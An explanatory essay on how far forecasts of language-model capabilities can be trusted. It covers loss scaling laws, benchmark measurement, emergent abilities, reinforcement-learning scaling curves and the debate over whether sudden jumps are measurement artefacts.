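# Whether forecasts of AI capabilities can be trusted when the mechanisms of emergence are poorly understood

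## Training loss, capabilities and the question of trust

Most forecasts of what future AI systems will be able to do concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most rest on regularities that researchers have measured but not derived from a theory. For example, as developers use more computing power for training, a model's average error in predicting text closely follows a smooth downward curve. Particular abilities, such as doing arithmetic or writing a working program, have often improved less smoothly. Some were missing from every small model and present in a large one, and researchers still cannot explain in detail why. Companies invest billions of dollars expecting further progress along the curve to keep producing useful abilities, and governments have to prepare for harmful ones, so it matters how far anyone can trust these forecasts.

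### What a language model learns to do

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, a very large set of values, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers do not write rules of grammar or tables of sums into the model.

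Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 nats. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6 nats, and if it was one, the loss is zero. Researchers average this over a large body of text, usually text kept out of training. Recipes, court judgments, computer code and occasional arithmetic problems all count toward the same average, each in proportion to how often it occurs.

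Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

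The stage described so far is pretraining, in which a model spends weeks or months predicting text, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a maths problem. Post-training also produced the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training or of computing power used while the model is running, but according to the same survey, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these two sources.

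### How a benchmark measures a capability

In this literature, a capability is the ability to do some task, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, shows how a typical test runs. The testers gave the model a question as text and let it continue, often after a few dozen worked examples. On multiple-choice tests, they checked which of the offered answers the model gave the highest probability. On open questions, they used the test's standard scoring rule, which in some cases required an exact match with the right answer. Under exact matching, an answer to a sum that is wrong by one digit gets the same score as a nonsensical one.

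Test scores depend a good deal on how testers prompt the model, so a low score may understate what it can do. The same GPT-3 model scored 34.2% on three-digit addition without worked examples and 80.4% with them, according to results collected in a survey on GPT-3 (2022). Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the test questions and answers in its training text, a problem known as contamination. GPT-3's developers tried to remove such overlaps, found afterwards that a bug had left some in, and could not afford to retrain the model. Even without these problems, scores are only a rough guide to practical use. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform on tests and how they perform at real work.

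### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) set out the puzzle in the form that most later writers have used. It argued that a large model's loss falls predictably as training resources increase, and that performance on many tasks tends to improve as loss falls, on average. But nobody can say in advance which specific things a given model will be able to do.

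The simplest example is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 as a family of eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens of text. Loss fell smoothly as computing power increased, and it stayed close to the trend that earlier researchers had fitted, even though the new models extended the range of computing power about a hundredfold. Accuracy on addition rose abruptly instead. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest got 80%.

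A forecaster who had only the smaller models could have made a good estimate of the largest model's loss from their losses. But the smaller models' addition scores were all near zero, and would have looked much the same whether the next model was about to learn addition or no model ever would.

The two patterns are compatible because any one task is, as Ganguli and colleagues put it, a "tiny slice" of what a model predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in every million, and that a model goes from guessing blindly among 1,000 possible answers to being certain of the right one. Its loss on those tokens drops from about 6.9 nats to zero, but its average loss drops by only about 0.000007 nats, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature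 on a given day.

However, OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the addition scores cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved steadily across that gap. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, later measured 100% accuracy on three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B, an open model with no post-training and less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Their sums were easier because none involved carrying a digit, but the comparison still suggests that the 2020 threshold was specific to one family of models and one way of training them, and would have misled forecasts about later models.

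Ganguli and colleagues gave two further examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would score about 25%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. The second example, in programming, is weaker. When a Google model grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%. That is a marked increase after very little change at smaller sizes, but most of the larger model's programs still failed.

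Test scores also cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. To illustrate this, the same researchers gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. They chose this use because they consider it wrong. The ability came with scale, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The model also showed a racial bias similar to that of COMPAS.

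A year later one of the paper's co-authors, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). Patel asked why scaling works at all, or why more computing power and data keep making models better. "I think the truth is that we still don't know," Amodei replied. He offered a rough explanation, which he called hand-waving. Language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, so each tenfold increase in scale might capture a bit more of the tail. That would make steady improvement plausible, but it did not explain to his satisfaction why the improvement is so smooth.

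Amodei made the same distinction as the 2022 paper. He said that loss is sometimes predictable "even to several significant figures", which is rare outside physics, while specific abilities are "very hard to predict". He recalled wondering, during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, when the models would learn arithmetic and when they would learn to code. He also said that the share of sums a model gets right may jump suddenly, but the probability it gives to the right answer can climb long before that, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Something continuous may therefore lie behind the jump, though Amodei said he did not understand it.

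Later research has narrowed the problem but not solved it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that forecasters can do quite well on a task once models have begun to improve at it. They knew of no method for predicting whether or when models would improve at a task on which every existing model still does no better than chance, and they proposed one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that two models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability because their parameters started from different random values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the problem much as Ganguli and colleagues did, with overall performance improving steadily while specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably. It adds that experts disagree about how unpredictable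 the jumps really are.

### The loss curve and the capability trend

Arguments about AI progress draw on two graphs, which people easily confuse. The *loss curve* plots a model's loss against the computing power used to train it. The *capability trend* plots some measure of the best available systems' capabilities over time.

A well-known capability trend is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Another is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right, so the index combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one figure, using at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning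 models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The loss curve comes from something close to an experiment, in which a developer trains models of several sizes with the same design and mixture of text and records the loss of each. The capability trend is more like a historical record. Its points are products that different companies released, with different designs, data and post-training, and the date on the horizontal axis stands in for everything that changed between releases. Besides the fivefold yearly growth in computing power, the *International AI Safety Report* lists training data growing about two and a half times a year and methods becoming two to six times more efficient. People have to pay for all of these improvements.

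So either pattern can change while the other holds. If investors stopped funding larger training runs, the capability trend would probably flatten, although every model still trained might have exactly the loss the curve predicts. The capability trend has arguably already changed in the other direction. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster at around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, and a change in post-training can cause this without altering the pretraining loss curve. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

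Amodei's more recent writing combines the loss curve with the capability trend. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes scaling laws, the fitted formulas behind the loss curve, as the observation that more computing power and more training tasks bring predictable gains in "essentially every cognitive skill" that researchers can measure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that they "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. This keeps computing power on the horizontal axis but replaces loss with capability on the vertical axis. It need not contradict what he said in 2023, since an average over many skills can rise steadily while individual skills change erratically. But a claim about capability needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence about loss.

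In a second interview with Patel, *"We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel observed that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that reinforcement learning now shows the same kind of regularity as pretraining. He said that scores on mathematics contests rise in step with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across many other kinds of task. Outsiders can examine the few such curves that companies have published, but they have to trust the companies about the rest.

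*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. Loss might therefore determine what a model can do without anyone being able to infer its capabilities from the loss curve.

The other question is whether it is reasonable to rely on the loss curve and the capability trend without knowing what causes them. Both have continued for years, which is some reason to expect them to keep going. But a forecaster who does not know why they hold will find it hard to say which change in data, design or training would end them.

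## What a smooth loss curve does and does not imply

### The formula behind the curve

Researchers usually describe the loss curve with a formula that takes two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

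E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A sentence that begins "She ordered a" could continue with "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but E stays the same.

The three-part form has some theoretical support, but its constants come from fitting. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted E, A, B, a and b to their losses. Theory suggests that a should be 0.5 for networks with only two layers, but the fit to these models gave 0.34.

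Their published values turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that it had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

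L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For example, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.974 nats, of which E accounts for 1.817, limited size for 0.082 and limited data for 0.075. At this end of the curve, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about a hundred times the computing power, and its loss would be less than a tenth of a nat lower, at about 1.886.

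### How far the loss curve extrapolates

A formula can fit its own data closely and still lead to bad decisions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws, in which each doubling of a quantity cuts the loss by the same percentage. For the number of parameters, the cut was about 5%. Their formulas had no equivalent of E, so the predicted loss would keep falling toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve would have to flatten before then.

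They also used their fits to work out how developers should use more computing power. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power DeepMind had used for Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60%, and scored higher on a wide range of other tests.

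Both groups had smooth curves. GPT-3's losses even stayed close to the earlier trend, but that trend described models trained in a particular way, and there was a better way to train them. Meanwhile, several developers had trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

Researchers did not explain the disagreement until 2024. Hoffmann's group had attributed part of it to the schedule for shrinking training adjustments over time. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result and found other causes: how Kaplan's group had counted the computation in a model's last layer, how long the warm-up at the start of training lasted, and whether researchers retuned the optimiser for each model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributed the bias to small models,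 a parameter count that left some parameters out, and the missing E term. These mundane details had changed the recommended model size severalfold.

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results from it. The company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power and c corresponds to E, to smaller models trained by the same method. None of them had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's own program code that was not in the training data, was very close to the fitted curve.

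OpenAI made this prediction in advance and over a very large range of scale, so it is strong evidence that loss can be predictable when one developer controls the whole process. The company had designed its training methods to make loss predictable, because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was impractical. But this is a single case, and OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or computing power, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's programming scores, which are harder to predict than loss.

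Other tests have gone less well. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the standard formula fitted the full Chinchilla data set well. But when they fitted it only to the runs that used less computing power, it predicted the larger runs less accurately, and its accuracy fell further as the gap in computing power widened. The largest run took 50 times more computing power than any run in the fit. A partial account of the mechanism did improve the forecast in this case. Li and Maddison derived their own formula from a simplified model of the training process, and it did better than the standard one on models of up to 2 billion parameters, at up to 1,000 times the computing power of the runs they fitted.

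*Small-Scale Experiments* traces much of the trouble to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

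Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned models, and a forecaster who fits a curve to carelessly tuned ones may find no pattern, or the wrong one. OpenAI similarly limited its claim about power laws to the loss of "properly-trained" models.

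Even careful tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* repeated the fit on independent samples of runs. The curves agreed closely near the data but then spread apart, because each sample gave a very different estimate of E, the loss floor. The other two terms shrink as models grow, so a distant forecast depends mostly on E, and the losses of small models are too far above the floor to show where it is. The mistaken and corrected Chinchilla fits also give different values of E, 1.69 and 1.82. That difference is larger than the total improvement the corrected formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

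Assumptions about E can reverse a practical conclusion. The same team compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. The versions differ in where they place a component that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. When the team let each version have its own E, the version that was behind in their experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes. When they assumed that both shared one E, it never did. They preferred the version that was ahead at sizes close to those tested, where the fit was most reliable.

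### What the average hides

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts a future model's loss, that average may give no sign of the ability that matters, as with GPT-3 and three-digit addition.

If a skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.5, the probability of the right token rises from about 0.7% to about 61%. But the average loss falls by only 4.5 divided by 100,000, or 0.000045 nats.

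No fit would show a change that small. In the analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, the standard error of E alone is 0.03 nats, more than 600 times larger than the change. By their formula, training Chinchilla with about 0.16% more computing power would reduce its average loss by the same amount.

A hundredfold increase in computing power would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.088 nats, and it would take nearly 2,000 skills of this kind to add up to that. The formula predicts the size of the reduction but not what produces it. The reduction might include a skill that a government would want to know about, or it might come from slightly better guesses about names and punctuation across millions of documents. This doesn't imply that skills appear suddenly, since a gradual improvement on so few tokens would be just as hard to see in the average loss.

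An obvious remedy is to look at the individual losses before averaging them. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's scores on 66 tasks would change during training. The network received the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 1.99 percentage points on average.

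For comparison, the researchers used a standard S-shaped formula that converts average loss into a task score. Its forecasts were off by 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future average loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. They also trained a version of their network that received only averaged probabilities. It did worse than the full version and, on eight of the ten main benchmarks, worse than a version that received no information about loss.

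These results suggest that averaging discards information a forecaster could use. They do not show how to forecast abilities that nobody has seen, because Hu and colleagues' method needs the first part of the training run. It also learns from runs where other models have already attempted many of the same kinds of task.

### When loss does track capability

There is also good evidence that loss and capability are closely connected. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time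 performed like a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these four, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores began to climb. All-or-nothing scoring could have created this threshold, so the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to the right answer on the two exam benchmarks, and they still found the threshold.

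A loss of 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss per token depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Another developer's models might reach the same abilities at a different loss. Du and colleagues found that, among models that share the same text and tokenization, loss is a much better guide to ability than size is.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied when such a connection holds. For over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models would move to a different curve.

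Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of text it could take in had little or no effect. The same was true of replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design. So two models that learned from the same data and reached the same loss should do about equally well on the tests, however their developers built them.

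However, this study measured loss on correct answers, which can improve while the score stays flat. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Mamba models never did better than chance, even though their loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve. A forecaster could have predicted that loss accurately without knowing when the models would start to do better than chance.

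The condition about training data also matters a great deal, because commercial developers add new sources and change their filters between model generations. When Hu and colleagues applied the S-shaped formula to two model families trained on other data, its errors were about four times larger than on new runs like those it was fitted to. Those families also differed in size and design, so the data may not account for all of the increase.

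Forecasting a capability from computing power takes two steps, predicting loss from computing power and then capability from loss. The formula for the loss curve covers the first step. Researchers learn the relationship between loss and capability by testing models, so they know it only down to the lowest loss anyone has reached. The relationship may be unknown at lower losses even if it is completely stable.

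In the same study, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the four difficult benchmarks. Someone who had only these models could have fitted a good loss curve and correctly assumed that equal loss means equal ability, but there would have been no evidence in the scores of a threshold at a loss of 2.2 or any other value.

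Loss becomes much more useful for predicting an ability once one model has crossed the threshold for it. Another model trained on the same data should gain the ability at the same loss, and the scaling formula gives an estimate of the computing power needed to reach that loss. Loss is therefore better suited to predicting when an existing ability will become cheap than to predicting which new abilities will appear.

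### Why reinforcement learning weakens the connection

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers need a separate curve to forecast those gains, with the compute used for reinforcement learning on the horizontal axis.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of such curves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip). They measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a set of problems that succeed, and fitted this formula:

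R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling it approaches as computing power C increases. Cmid is the computing power that produces half of the total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, but the fitted ceilings were often much lower than 100%.

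In the largest test, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. But this only doubled the compute, whereas the GPT-4 loss prediction extrapolated to at least 10,000 times as much. The test also extended a run already under way, which used a method the team had chosen partly because it scaled predictably.

The ceilings are the main reason pretraining loss is not enough. Khatri and colleagues started from the same pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and changed details of the reinforcement learning. With one early version of their method, they raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision, though the pretraining loss was identical. When they repeated a run three times, the ceiling varied by only about 0.02, so chance is unlikely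 to explain the difference. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so choosing a method by its early results would have led to the wrong choice.

The researchers predicted the model's performance on unseen maths problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate maths contest generally rose too, but in runs with small batches of problems, results on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the original collection was still rising. The researchers left open how well such curves predict performance on other kinds of problem.

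Some evidence suggests that pretraining loss remains informative. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, among the models it tested, lower pretraining loss consistently went with better performance after reinforcement learning. The relationship was looser before reinforcement learning, when the models had only practised on worked examples, and became more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. In that experiment, reinforcement learning seems to have brought out differences between the pretrained models that earlier tests only partly showed.

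This fits with the other results if the reinforcement learning method stays the same. Among models that go through identical later training, the one with the lower loss will probably do better. Loss is a much less reliable guide when developers use different methods and data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar pretraining compute differ widely in reasoning and following instructions, partly because of post-training and data selection. It therefore proposes estimating the performance developers could attain with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of a single expected score.

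Researchers also disagree about the shape of the reinforcement learning curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one, in which scores rise by the same amount each time the total computation doubles. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on maths alone and once on maths with some programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation.

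Over the first 200 steps, both formulas matched the scores almost perfectly, and their curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They diverged only when extrapolated. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming levelled off on several tests, where the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were generally reliable for maths but much less so for programming and planning.

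The paper also derives the two formulas from a simplified model in which reinforcement learning changes how often a system uses each of its reasoning strategies. In this model, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of computing power, so even this account of the mechanism does not show which one to extrapolate.

This affects how much weight to give companies' claims about reinforcement learning, such as Amodei's about maths contests. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta has also reported a straight line, in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. Such a line may continue for a long time, or it may be the middle of an S-shaped curve whose ceiling nobody has yet reached. The two could look the same over the range the companies have measured.

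## Sudden, unpredicted and unexplained: three senses of emergence

Researchers often call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and a larger one has it. They also use the word for progress that is sudden, unpredicted or unexplained. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, journalists, researchers and members of Congress have all discussed emergent capabilities, often with some confusion about what the term means and implies.

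### One definition, several claims

The usual starting point is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. It defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition only compares small models with large ones, but the paper adds three claims. The first is that as scale increases, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. The second is that the ability could not have been predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models. The third is that there were "few compelling explanations" for why abilities appear in this way.

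Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, forecasters can't predict an ability that small models lack from those models' scores on the task alone, but they might if they also knew how much probability the models gave to the right answers.

One of the paper's cases shows how missing predictions and missing explanations can combine. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a change to either. The flat scores gave no sign that more scale would be enough, and without an explanation for them, the developers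 proposed a remedy that turned out to be unnecessary.

"Smaller" and "larger" are also imprecise. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, on which GPT-3 and LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, scored close to chance. A version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better than chance on all 14. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design differences may explain this, and say that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models.

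Other writers define emergence differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) repeats a list of rival definitions that Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni compiled from the literature. One defines an emergent property as anything a model does without explicit training for it, and another as anything the model learned from its pretraining data. A model could acquire either kind of ability gradually and predictably, so these definitions have no direct bearing on forecasting.

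### Three properties that can come apart

An ability is *sudden* if most of its improvement on a stated measure happens within a small part of a stated range of scale. It is *unpredicted* if a stated method, applied to smaller models, would not have shown roughly when it would appear. It is *unexplained* if nobody knows the mechanism, meaning the parts and processes in the model or its training that produce it.

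A definition of emergence has to include the measure and the method because whether a capability counts as emergent can change with them. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt taken together, so the same model can show emergence with one prompt but not another.

The choice of model sizes affects how sudden an improvement looks. BIG-Bench defined an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical step between one model size and the next (the square root of the median squared step). Suppose five models of increasing size score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80%. The typical step is 1 point, so the emergence score is 80. If a developer then trains three more models between the last two in size, and they score 20, 40 and 60%, the typical step becomes 17 points and the emergence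 score falls to about 4.7, even though the original five models are unchanged.

Some everyday cases show that the three properties are independent:

| Case | Sudden? | Unpredicted? | Unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boiling at sea level | Yes, in volume | No | No |
| A scheduled solar eclipse | Yes, in daylight | No | No |
| A lunar eclipse, for a Babylonian astronomer | Yes, in moonlight | No | Yes |
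| Moore's law | No | No | Largely |
| A lottery win, paid at once | Yes, in wealth | Yes | No |
| A lottery win, paid monthly over 30 years | No | Yes | No |

Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without a physical theory of why it held. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Engineers can explain how they achieved each doubling, but no physical law fixed the pace. A lottery win has an ordinary cause, but the winner could not have predicted it.

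Boiling water also shows that predictability depends on the forecaster's method. Someone who had measured water's volume only between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius would see a smooth curve of slight expansion, with no sign that the water would soon turn into steam with more than a thousand times the volume. A physicist, however, can calculate when the water will boil.

By these definitions, GPT-3's three-digit addition was sudden under exact marking, as far as one can tell from eight models. It was also unpredicted by anyone extrapolating the smaller models' scores, and unexplained. The loss curve is gradual, and developers have sometimes predicted it very well, but it is still largely unexplained.

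### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford University, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a family of models, the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with size.
2. Many benchmarks do not measure that probability. They give credit only if the whole answer is right, or only if the model ranks the right option highest.
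3. Marking of this kind can turn a smooth rise into a steep one.
4. Small tests hide the start of the rise, because they record rare successes as zero. Testing only a few large models hides intermediate scores at the upper end.
5. Therefore, a steep rise in a benchmark score does not by itself show a steep change in the models.

To illustrate, they assume that a model's loss on each token falls as a power of its size. The probability p of getting a token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1. If an answer has k tokens and the model must get all of them right, then:

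accuracy ≈ p^k

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, but say the results still resemble the published jumps.

Here is what the formula gives for an answer of 10 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about 0.001 |
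| 0.8 | 2 | about 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | about 0.60 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the benchmark score rises by about 11 percentage points. The next rise, from 0.8 to 0.95, is half as large but adds about 49 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

The formula also shows how a small test can miss an ability. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, enough for the researchers to see that it had some ability.

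The weakest premise is that per-token accuracy rises smoothly. The paper supports it with scaling laws for loss, but loss is an average, and a smooth average can hide an abrupt improvement on a rare kind of token, so the premise needs testing on each task. The argument also explains only the shape of a graph. The mechanism by which a model gets better at predicting the digits of a sum remains unknown.

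### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. When answers of four or five digits had to be entirely right, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size.

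They also generated more test questions and kept the strict marking. All four models did better than chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the sums. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is the strongest of their tests, because it removes much of the apparent jump without changing what counts as a right answer. However, four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the largest had about 26 times as many parameters as the next.

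On BIG-Bench, the researchers could query fewer models, so they mostly analysed published results. Of the 39 measures in use, at most five showed possible emergence. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of them appeared under two measures. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right multiple-choice option highest. This is what we would expect if the mirage argument is right, but it would be weaker evidence if those two measures were also the most common ones.

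A more direct test used LaMDA, whose answers were public. When the researchers rescored tasks on which it had shown a jump under multiple-choice marking, this time using the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right one, so the score improves when that probability rises from 10% to 40%, even though the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

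Schaeffer and colleagues add that some apparent emergence could be due to chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million). With so many curves, a few may jump because of noise alone.

In their last test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained several kinds of image model, in which nobody had reported emergent abilities, and scored them on strict pass-or-fail measures. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly when judged by average error, but the ability seemed to appear abruptly when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classify handwritten characters or digits showed the same pattern when they got credit only for classifying a whole group correctly. These experiments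 show that the scoring method can produce a jump, but they can't show that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

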